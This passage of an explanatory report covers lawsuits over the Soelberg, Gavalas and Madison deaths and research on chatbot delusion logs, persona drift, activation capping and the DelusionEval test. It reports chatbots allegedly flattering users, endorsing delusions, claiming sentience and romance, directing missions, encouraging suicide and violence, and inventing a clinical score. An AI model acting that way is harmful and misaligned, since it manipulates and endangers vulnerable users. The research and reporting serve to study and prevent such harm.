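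Fortune (2025) reported that none of the public chats specifically discusses Soelberg killing his mother or himself. Her estate says that OpenAI has declined to provide the other chats, so outsiders cannot know whether he told ChatGPT what he planned or how it replied. There is strong evidence that the chatbot affirmed his fears of his mother, but much weaker evidence that these replies led him to kill her, given seven years of police reports. Even his estate's lawyers wrote of a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*.

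Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who reviewed Soelberg's accounts for the newspaper, found themes of persecution and messianic importance that are common in psychosis. He had treated 12 patients in a year whose psychiatric emergencies involved AI use. He argued that "psychosis thrives when reality stops pushing back" and that a chatbot can weaken that pushback. Under this explanation, Soelberg's illness could have begun long before the chats and become more dangerous during them.

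### Gavalas and the missions

Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, an executive at his father's debt relief company in Jupiter, Florida. The public knows the chats only through the account of the father's lawyers and press reports based on it. There are no videos like Soelberg's to check that account against, so the evidence is weaker than in Soelberg's case, though the allegations are more serious.

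The lawsuit describes a decline that took only the last seven weeks of Gavalas's life, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. His father says it ended in a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. He also calls his son a "vulnerable user", which doesn't make clear whether Gavalas was ill before he began talking to Gemini.

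According to the lawyers, Gemini called itself his wife and addressed him as "my king". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports their claim that Gemini told him it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two of them were deeply in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity. Gemini also allegedly told him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Joel Gavalas, his father and employer, was well placed to notice that something was wrong, but if his son believed the accusation, he had a reason not to confide in his father.

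The missions allegedly began on 29 September. According to O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press, Gemini allegedly guided Gavalas towards staging a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport that would leave no records or witnesses. The aim was to seize a humanoid robot, apparently for the chatbot to use as a body. He went to the area but gave up the plan. Fine Day Radio reported that he turned back after Gemini warned him of government surveillance, while other accounts of the complaint mention a truck that never arrived. There may have been more than one mission, or Gemini may have made the surveillance claim to explain the missing truck.

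The Gavalas allegations are the strongest allegations of coercion in the cases so far. Soelberg's chatbot told him to observe his mother, and Raine's and Shamblin's chatbots responded to plans the users had brought to them. Gavalas's lawyers allege that Gemini itself gave the orders, in a scenario where federal agents were closing in. Commands combined with a threat that leaves no safe alternative are coercion as this report uses the term. The lawyers also allege that he travelled to a particular place on a particular day, which investigators could check against phone records and the times of Gemini's messages.

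The full log would show whether Gavalas or Gemini introduced the robot and the war. If Gavalas had asked for a spy story, a model that played along might have produced much of this without any change in its goals. His lawyers argue that such role-play is itself dangerous, because Gemini's design lets it sustain immersive narratives for weeks and seem sentient. Role-play stops being harmless when the user leaves home to act on it, and Gemini should have dropped the story then, regardless of who started it.

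After the missions failed, Gemini allegedly began to encourage suicide. On 1 October it set a countdown and assured Gavalas that his mind would pass into digital form, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that when he said he was terrified of dying, Gemini replied that he was not choosing to die but "choosing to arrive". The countdown put him under time pressure, and answering his fear with affection was emotional manipulation. He died the next day, and his father found him days later.

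### Google's answer

Google said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said the chatbot told Gavalas that he was talking to an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The family's lawyers say that no safeguard took effect and that no person ever intervened.

The first half of Google's defence is weak against this delusion. A reminder that Gemini was an AI would contradict a user who thought he was writing to a human, but it would have fitted Gavalas's alleged belief that he was married to a conscious AI. To challenge him, Gemini would have had to write that it was not conscious, did not love him and had no body waiting for it. Google's short statement doesn't establish whether it did.

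The hotline referrals matter more, and the logs could confirm that they were made. As in Raine's case, their value depends on the messages around them. If the chatbot gives a user a crisis number and then another mission, it has given the user contradictory instructions.

BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports the lawyers' claim that Google's moderation system flagged the account 38 times for "sensitive" queries, a category that covers violence, self-harm and illegal activity. That is more than five flags a week. The lawyers say that nobody reviewed the conversations or restricted the account, which Google disputes. The flags seem to conflict with their claim that no self-harm detection was triggered. Both could be true if the system recorded the flags without responding to them, or if the flags concerned only violence.

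Google also pointed to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. Google released that model after Gavalas died, so the result does not show how the earlier model answered him.

### Madison and the prophecy

Christian Faith Madison, a certified accountant and former college softball player with a young son, started using ChatGPT in December 2024, at first for help with emails, work and the costs of running a car. AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026) gives the fullest account of the 50-page complaint, which lawyers filed for her son in California in June 2026. The case became public that July, and some later reports wrongly give July as the filing date.

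Madison's conversations grew longer and turned to religion and to institutions she thought were failing people. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT called her a genius, then a friend, and that the two came to address each other as lovers. It told her that she had given it a soul, and it named itself Virehn. She wrote down prophecies, and the chatbot interpreted them and compiled them into religious texts that often focused on pain, death and sacrifice. Like Soelberg, whose chatbot had supplied evidence for a conspiracy, she could take what the chatbot wrote as outside confirmation, although it was based on her own messages, as his was on his.

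Madison had confided mental health struggles to the chatbot, so she was already in some distress during the early months, whatever the cause. This then became obvious to people around her when she missed work for several days without answering messages. When her boss contacted her, she replied, "Just rest. God is coming," and the firm dismissed her. The lawyers blame ChatGPT for separating her from her partner, friends and family. But psychotic illness also commonly makes people withdraw, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the illness or the isolation came first.

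When Madison told ChatGPT that she was spiralling, it answered that she was in "rebirth's waiting room". *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Dupré, 2026) quotes another of its messages with some words omitted: "You are not delusional... You are prophetic." The denial suggests that Madison had asked whether she was delusional, or had said that somebody else thought so. The omitted words could soften the reply, but it would be safe only if they reversed it entirely.

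In April 2025 Madison attempted to harm herself and spent several days in a psychiatric ward. The hospital stay is the most important event in the case for prevention, because trained staff had her in their care, away from her ordinary routine, about two months before her death. If nobody there asked about chatbots, she could go home and resume the conversation. ChatGPT also became able to draw on old chats that month, so it might have brought up the mission in a new conversation even if she had not mentioned it.

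The lawyers allege that the chatbot continued to write about sacrifice after her discharge and promised that she would return in a purified form. Slovenske novice's *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice*, a Slovenian report that relays the Daily Mail, says that on the day of her death she asked whether she could go ahead and the chatbot told her that she had permission. This account is third-hand and the message is translated, but it agrees with the lawyers' statement in the Alabama report that she acted with ChatGPT's "direction and clearance". If the log confirms it, the chatbot gave her permission to die when she asked for it, and no dispute about her earlier health would excuse that reply.

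OpenAI did not answer Dupré's request for comment. The Slovenian newspaper reported that the company expressed condolences, said ChatGPT was no substitute for medical or psychiatric care, and said it was improving its safeguards with mental health experts. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* adds that OpenAI disputes the allegations. OpenAI has not publicly offered an alternative reading of her messages, though it did for Raine's.

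### What the chatbots did with doubt

Soelberg asked ChatGPT to assess his sanity, and it told him he was sane, citing a made-up clinical score. When Madison reported a symptom, ChatGPT agreed that something was happening to her but treated feeling worse as a sign of progress. Madison's kind of delusion may be harder to escape. A person whom a chatbot has declared sane might still notice later that he is not sleeping or has lost his friends, but someone who has learned to see such things as stages of a rebirth no longer recognises them as warnings.

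Unlike in the earlier examples, Gavalas was not asking Gemini whether a belief was true on 1 October. He was telling it that he was afraid to die. Fear of dying protects people, including people with delusions. Gemini's alleged reply redefined death as an arrival, which removed the reason for his fear and left his other beliefs intact.

As Brooks did with his reality checks, all three raised their doubts with a chatbot whose input probably contained the story they doubted. In these three cases the chatbot was also a character in that story, with a name or title and a bond to the user. Virehn had called itself the "guardian of your mind" before Madison reported that her mind was failing. Reassurance is a plausible next line for such a character. Ars Technica (2026) described a similar pattern in the lawsuit of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. In his logs, ChatGPT persisted after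 he said he feared he was delusional.

A better answer might not have helped. Schmitt contradicted Soelberg directly and lost the friendship, and Soelberg might have abandoned a sceptical chatbot just as quickly, or looked for one that agreed. Psychiatrists know that arguing rarely changes a fixed belief. But Soelberg had not asked for Schmitt's opinion, whereas in July he was asking the chatbot for one. It could have declined to judge his sanity, avoided discussing the vodka bottle, and urged him to speak to a doctor that day.

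A safeguard would have needed to do even less in Madison's case, because she had written that she was spiralling. ChatGPT could have responded well by starting with that, without deciding whether her theology was false or her mission real.

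## What 391,562 messages from 19 harmed users show

The public has only excerpts from the chats of Soelberg, Gavalas and Madison, but Moore and colleagues had logs of entire conversations, so they could count how often a chatbot praised a user or claimed to be conscious. Many of their 19 participants came from the Human Line Project, and others had already told their stories to journalists. Allan Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

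### The participants and their logs

Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and nine discussed at length whether the AI was sentient. Six performed rituals with the chatbot, such as a coded greeting meant to prove that it was still the same one. Four believed they had supernatural powers, three felt that someone was watching them, and two reported discoveries to the authorities. A single log could contain several of these themes.

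Some of the logs began as innocently as Brooks's question about pi. One participant asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot speak as one of the characters and fell in love with that character after the chatbot wrote love letters. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

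The logs vary widely in size. The largest has 121,415 messages, 31% of the collection, in 984 conversations over 583 days. The two largest make up almost half the collection. Five participants supplied only one conversation each, the shortest of which has 125 messages.

Conversation lengths are just as uneven. The median conversation has 14 messages, the mean is about 82, and the longest has 5,067. The shorter half of the conversations contains at most about 33,000 messages, or 8.5% of the total. A figure such as "21% of chatbot messages" therefore mostly describes long conversations, even though most were short.

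### Twenty-eight labels, applied by a language model

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing one kind of message. Eighteen are for the chatbot's messages and ten for the user's. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Each code has rules for what to exclude. For example, a message counts as delusional thinking if the writer seems to sincerely believe something impossible or extremely implausible, but fiction, jokes, common religious beliefs and astrology do not count.

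A language model labelled the messages. For each code, it received a message and the three before it, picked out any quotations that fitted, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the message if its score reached a cutoff, which was 7 for some codes and 9 for others.

They checked the results on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Half were messages that the model had marked and half were random. Three people rated each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, but two raters who often answer "no" will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

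κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model and the humans would agree about 49% of the time by chance, given how often each answered "yes". Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The paper gives 0.566. The human raters reached only 0.613 among themselves, on a version of kappa for three raters, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

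The model mostly erred by marking too many messages. It missed 8 of the 191 messages that the human majority marked, but it marked 116 that the majority rejected. Among the random messages, it marked 49 and the humans marked 25. Many of the study's rates are therefore probably too high, though the model was much more accurate on some codes than others. The table gives the main rates and, for each code, how many of the model's marked messages the human majority confirmed.

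| Kind of message | Sender | Average share of that sender's messages | Confirmed by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its own abilities | Chatbot | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarises what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
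| Claims or implies that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | Chatbot | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | User | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| Shows delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Expresses romantic interest | User | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The 21.2% figure for claims of sentience is one of the more reliable results, since the raters rejected only one of the marked messages. The 15.5% figure for users' delusional thinking is less certain. If a third of those labels are wrong throughout the logs, the true rate is closer to 10%, plus any messages the model missed. Twenty messages per code are too few to correct any rate precisely.

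The shares are averages that count each participant equally, however much they wrote. On average, the model marked 9.1% of a participant's chatbot messages as romantic. In total it marked 45,086, which is roughly 23% of all chatbot messages if chatbots wrote about half of the 391,562 messages. Romantic exchanges must therefore have been concentrated in some of the largest logs.

Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages and signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages. Ordinary encouragement accounts for most of the sycophancy figure, because the affirmation code alone covers 65% and includes phrases such as "Great idea". The delusion figure is three times the rate of users' delusional thinking because it also includes the chatbot's messages and several looser codes. One of these codes covers mystical themes such as awakening, souls and resonance, which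 a user can discuss without having a delusion.

### Romance, sentience and the length of a conversation

All 19 participants wrote as if the chatbot had feelings or awareness, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it did. Jared Moore, quoted by Stanford University (2026), said some users thought they had found "a uniquely conscious chatbot". That belief often came before others. In the researchers' reading of the logs, participants then used the supposedly conscious chatbot to make scientific discoveries, or came to fear that its developers would erase it.

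The number of participants counted as expressing romantic interest depends on how many romantic messages are required. Moore and colleagues give 15 of 19 on their project page, but the first version of their paper also mentions romantic messages in all 19 logs. The lower figure probably counts only participants who wrote at least five such messages, since the paper's frequency table lists 15 of them. The other four logs may each contain only a stray or mislabelled message.

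When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it claimed sentience were 3.9 times. The chatbots clearly continued romantic exchanges once they had begun. But the baseline comes from all the logs, including those with almost no romance, so the ratios also reflect how romantic messages cluster together. They do not show how a chatbot would respond to a user's first declaration of love.

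The study's most quoted result concerns length. For each code, the researchers took every message that could carry it and fitted this equation:

log(R) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂f + error

R is the number of messages left in the conversation, x is 1 if the message fits the code and 0 if it does not, and f is the fraction of the conversation already over. For a given f, e raised to the power β₁ is the remaining length after messages that fit the code divided by the remaining length after messages that do not. This ratio was above 2 for romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot. Conversations also tended to continue longer after claims of sentience, but the paper's wording leaves the size of that effect unclear.

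Nobody can know f until the conversation has ended, so this result cannot be used as a forecast. For a given f, the remaining length, R = (1 − f)T, depends only on the total length T. A message at the halfway point has 100 messages after it in a conversation of 200 and 200 after it in a conversation of 400, whatever its content. The equation therefore compares total lengths, so the finding is that romantic messages tend to occur in conversations about twice as long as those where other messages occur.

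Declarations of love might keep people talking, which would be the most worrying explanation. A long conversation may also give the user and chatbot more time to become intimate, or lonely users may write both more messages and more affectionate ones. The equation has no term for individual participants, so a few romantic users who always wrote at length could produce the whole effect. Romance was not assigned at random, as manipulative goodbyes were in the experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors. An experiment that randomly assigned romance would have to avoid harming its participants.

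### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

After checking the model's labels by hand, the researchers kept 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones from users. They then looked at the labels on the three messages after each one, normally two chatbot replies with a user message in between. The shares below overlap because one reply can both comfort a user and give bad advice.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
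|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind the message | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or, for suicide, referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 7 messages and violence in response to about 27. The text of the paper's first version says they encouraged violence in 17% of cases, which is almost certainly an error. They discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, and Moore and colleagues give 33.3% for encouragement on their project page.

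The difference between the columns suggests that these chatbots were much better trained to respond to suicide than to violence. OpenAI's training on how to respond to suicidal users may not have carried over to users who threatened someone else.

But only a language model labeled the chatbots' replies. Human raters checked ten messages it had marked as encouraging violence and ten it had marked as discouraging it, and confirmed three of each. The labels may be more accurate directly after a real threat, when a reply about revenge is less likely to be a metaphor, but both percentages could still be far off. Only two participants wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones, so the table describes how chatbots treated a few people.

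In one exchange in the paper, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot accepted that she had been killed and only asked him to wait. It suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

These counts do not show whether chatbots strengthen users' delusions or only echo delusions that would have grown anyway. People with psychosis built delusions around radio and television long before chatbots existed, and psychiatrists do not usually conclude that the broadcasts made them ill. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on 390,447 messages from the same 19 people.

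They reduced each message to a single fact, whether or not it endorsed a delusion, and asked how well earlier messages predict later ones. Their model has four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's messages to the same user's later messages, and from the chatbot's messages to its own later ones. Each pathway has a running total of influence, z, which changes from one step to the next:

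new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

u is 1 if the previous message on that pathway endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast the influence fades. If every message is delusional and influence halves at every step, z levels off at 1. If influence instead takes ten steps to halve, z rises towards 14, because each message adds to the influence left from earlier ones. A long conversation can therefore build up a strong influence from messages that each have a small effect.

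The model then multiplies each z by a strength, β, which it estimates from the logs. For a user's message, it adds the results for the two pathways that lead to the user:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β(chatbot to user) × z(chatbot to user) + β(user to user) × z(user to user)

The odds are the chance that the message is delusional divided by the chance that it is not, and α is the starting level for that participant. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. The researchers also fitted a version without the pathway from chatbot to user, which represents a chatbot that only echoes the user. The full model fitted the logs substantially better, even in a statistical test that accounts for its extra parameters.

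| Pathway | Average increase in log-odds | Messages with odds raised at least 7.4 times | Later messages over which the influence persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.09 | 25.8% | 17 |
| User to the same user's later messages | 0.39 | 2.8% | 10 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 0.8% | 9 |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 3.2% | 4 |

An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds. The chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest predictor of whether it would endorse a delusion again, and their influence lasted longest. Users had a sharp but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was steadier and lasted longer. The ranges of uncertainty for the three smaller averages overlap, so only the first row clearly differs from the others.

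Mehta and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is only part of the problem. In their account, a user may start a delusion, but the chatbot keeps it going by staying consistent with what it has already written. One would expect this from how a language model continues a transcript. It also fits Brooks's case, where he got different answers from ChatGPT, which had its own earlier praise in the conversation, and Gemini, which did not.

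The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table may suggest. The researchers tested for Granger causality, which means that earlier messages help to predict later ones, not necessarily that they cause them. Once a conversation has turned to a secret theory of physics, the next 20 replies will tend to be about that theory, and the analysis will count this as the chatbot's influence on itself even if the user chose the subject. The labelling may add to the effect, because the language model was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, and a delusional context could have influenced the label.

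Errors in the labels may also make the chatbot's pathway look relatively strong. Human raters confirmed 75% of the chatbot messages marked as delusional and 67% of the user messages. Random errors usually make a connection look weaker, so the model may underestimate the pathways that involve the less accurate user labels by more. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every label as correct.

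The analysis also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. This is reasonable for the chatbot's input when memory is off, but a user's beliefs carry over between chats. The analysis therefore leaves out any influence that built up over weeks of separate conversations, which may be a large part of the chatbot's effect on people such as Soelberg.

If self-consistency does sustain delusions, a safety test that checks only a chatbot's first reply to a deluded user will miss much of the danger. Mehta and colleagues want tests of whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false, using real conversations where possible. Researchers have since built one such test, DelusionEval, from these logs. Mehta and colleagues' model covers only endorsements, so it cannot predict whether a correction at message 200 would have changed the user's mind.

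### People and messages the logs leave out

The study probably missed most people who still believe they have awakened a conscious machine, because they are unlikely to join a support group for victims. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who believed they had been through such a spiral. Interviews can show how the experience felt, but this sample has the same bias because it also depended on who came forward.

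GPT-4o wrote most of the messages whose source is known. Ten participants mainly used it, one mainly used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. GPT-5 wrote 11.8% of the identifiable messages and still produced sycophantic and delusional replies, but there were too few GPT-5 messages to compare the two models. The results also don't show how the models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT behave.

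Even the most complete files omit part of what happened. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT saves a separate branch, and the researchers followed only one branch of each conversation. A user who regenerated an answer until it agreed with him would appear to have received agreement at once. The researchers also removed hidden entries, such as system instructions and other background text, which can affect replies. If ChatGPT's memory supplied an old delusion through a hidden entry, the chatbot would appear to have raised it unprompted.

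The lack of a comparison group matters most for the most common codes. Chatbots also encourage people who are revising essays or planning holidays, and a rate of 65% might be normal for GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues warn that several of their codes also fit harmless conversations, and they do not claim that the codes can distinguish delusional logs from ordinary ones. Applying the same codes to equally heavy users who came to no harm would show which behaviours are more common among harmed users. The researchers have asked companies to share anonymised data that includes borderline cases, with worrying patterns of use but no reported injury.

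## Experiments on whether length itself makes models worse

The logs of the 19 harmed users can't show whether length itself made the chatbots' replies worse, because the subject, the user's state of mind and the chatbot's replies all changed as a conversation went on. An experiment can keep the user's latest message the same and change only the text before it. Several teams have run such experiments, or similar ones, and the results depend heavily on the model and on what the earlier text contains.

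### How earlier text could change a reply

The simplest explanation is that a chatbot imitates its own earlier replies, which fits the analysis by Mehta and colleagues. If imitation were the only cause, the harm would depend on the number of bad replies in the context window, and a 300-turn conversation about recipes would cause none.

A model may also adapt to the user's framing, as Microsoft suspected when Bing's chatbot took on the tone of its testers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect by asking models the same question before and after they debated or read about the subject. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Models also shifted without a debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its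 answers to political questions after reading long political texts.

More exposure did not always bring more change. When one model tried to persuade another, the models' stated positions moved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation continued. Models generally shifted more the longer they read conservative books, but progressive books shifted them early on or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

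Geng and colleagues also blacked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts. They concluded that a text's overall framing matters more than particular facts in it. But when Grok 4 received only the related sentences from conservative texts, it still changed 77% to 90% of its answers, so specific content may also be enough to cause shifts. A good argument should sometimes change an answer, so a shift is not always a fault. None of these tests involved a distressed user.

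Early instructions may also lose influence. To choose each next word, a model gives more weight to some parts of the earlier text than to others. This weighting is called attention. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that a persona set in the system prompt faded within a few turns as the model gave the prompt less attention. This could do harm whatever the subject of the conversation, because messages about recipes also draw attention away from the prompt. But much of a chatbot's caution comes from training, which changes the model itself rather than adding text to the conversation, so fading attention would weaken a written rule more directly than a trained habit.

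### The assistant axis

A language model can at first continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Training it to be a chatbot teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a way to measure, inside the model, how far a reply has moved from that character.

As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) the same 240 questions, to answer in 275 roles such as consultant, prophet and ghost, and also without a role. They averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average for the normal assistant minus the average for all the roles that the model had fully adopted. A reply's position on the axis is its projection:

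projection = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Here h is the list of activations and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. A high value means the model is writing much as the trained assistant would, and a low value means it is closer to some other character. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma far towards the low end, the models produced mystical, theatrical prose.

They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or asked about the model's own awareness. All four kinds of conversation had the same maximum length, so the number of turns alone can't explain the drift.

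The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model therefore mostly followed the user's latest message rather than drifting steadily in one direction. In one conversation, Qwen played a criminal information broker at the user's request, then returned to the assistant range after a series of practical questions. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but then refused the next one in half of the attempts.

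This seems to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' analysis, in which the chatbot's earlier messages best predicted another endorsement, but the two teams measured different things in different models. The user's latest message may largely determine which character the model plays, and the earlier replies determine what that character has already claimed. Fifteen turns may also be too few for many endorsements to build up.

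In a separate test with only two turns, replies to harmful questions were more often harmful when the model had started far from the assistant end, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. But distance alone does not make a reply harmful, because the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant end and the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping:

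new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and the projection is 2. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The cap leaves everything in the activations that does not lie along the axis as it was, so the model can still respond to the subject. The researchers applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

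The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. They also replayed several troubling conversations with the same user messages. In one, a simulated user believed that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the cap, it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

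The replays are good evidence that drift contributed to those replies, because the cap was the only thing the researchers changed directly. But they cover only a handful of simulated conversations, and none of the three models was among the most capable at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on GPT-4o, because it requires access to the model's activations.

### DelusionEval: the same messages with more history

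In the Brooks case, the reporters gave other models excerpts from his chat but did not compare their answers with and without that history. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to doing so. It used 589 stretches of real conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the 19 harmed users.

For a stretch with ten user messages, the model under test writes ten separate replies. It first receives only the opening user message. For the second reply, it receives that message, the original chatbot's answer and the next user message, and so on to the end. The researchers never put the tested model's own replies into the history, so every model faces the same text. GPT-5.1 then labels each reply for one of 16 behaviours, with the same kind of scores and cutoffs as in the study of the 19 users' logs. A model's result for behaviour a is:

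Sₐ = Σₕ Σᵤ s(a, h, u) / Σₕ Uₕ

s is 1 if the reply to user message u in history h shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Uₕ is the number of replies tested in that history, so Sₐ is simply the share of all tested replies that show the behaviour. Users who supplied more stretches count for more, and the number per user ranged from 3 to 99.

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length on only one model, GPT-5.4, by placing up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch. In stretches where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the earlier messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

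The rise of 11 points may partly reflect a change in the sample. With 350 added messages, the researchers could use only stretches that came at least 350 messages into a conversation, while the 30.0% figure also includes stretches from near the beginning. Later stretches may have been harder to answer well. The researchers repeated the comparison using the same stretches throughout for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm, where all the stretches came from six users. The score also covers every reply in a stretch, so some failures may be answers to messages that did not mention suicide.

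GPT-5.4 could also have done worse because the added text contained more bad replies to imitate. The researchers tested this with a second equation:

y = α + β₁(N / 100) + β₂(p / 0.1) + error

y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. β₁ therefore estimates what another 100 messages do when p stays the same. They raised the share of replies that expressed affection or a special bond by about 6 percentage points and the share of delusional replies by about 4. They lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4 points. Imitation of the same behaviour can't account for all of these changes.

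However, p leaves out many other influences. A user may have become more desperate over those messages, or the chatbot may have declared its love long before the subject of suicide came up. The equation includes the influence of such things in the effect of N. It therefore measures the effect of including more of these particular conversations, all of them from people who came to harm. Putting 350 messages of homework help before the same suicidal message would show the effect of length alone, but DelusionEval did not include that condition.

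Sycophancy did not change measurably with added history, and neither did encouraging or facilitating harm. GPT-5.4 became more likely to omit a warning but not clearly more likely to help someone hurt themselves. The sycophancy result fits the Brooks logs, where the flattery began on the first day.

### Differences between models

All the models in DelusionEval replied to the shorter stretches of up to 20 messages. The table shows the percentage of their replies with each of three behaviours.

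| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot in the logs | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

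A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rarely endorsed a delusion but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Larger and newer models were not reliably better, and extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. GPT-5.4 did considerably better than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 got worse with more history, but the researchers did not test whether the other models do too.

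The original chatbot's rates are high partly because the researchers looked for stretches where it behaved badly, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. Moore and colleagues expected this, but they add that the original chats may have used system prompts, memories or a different version of GPT-4o that the test lacks. Replaying the chats without memory could therefore make a model look safer than it was for the user.

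The test also gives a model a history containing another model's replies. A conversation with GPT-5.4 might never have reached the point where GPT-4o declared its love. The test is still realistic when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot and a user reopens an old chat, because the new model has to continue from the old model's replies. But DelusionEval cannot show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next, because the next user message always comes from the original log.

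### When history helps a model recognise danger

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a simulated conversation with a user who came to believe that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the study compared replies to the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on both. The differences between models reportedly grew as the history accumulated, and not every model got worse.

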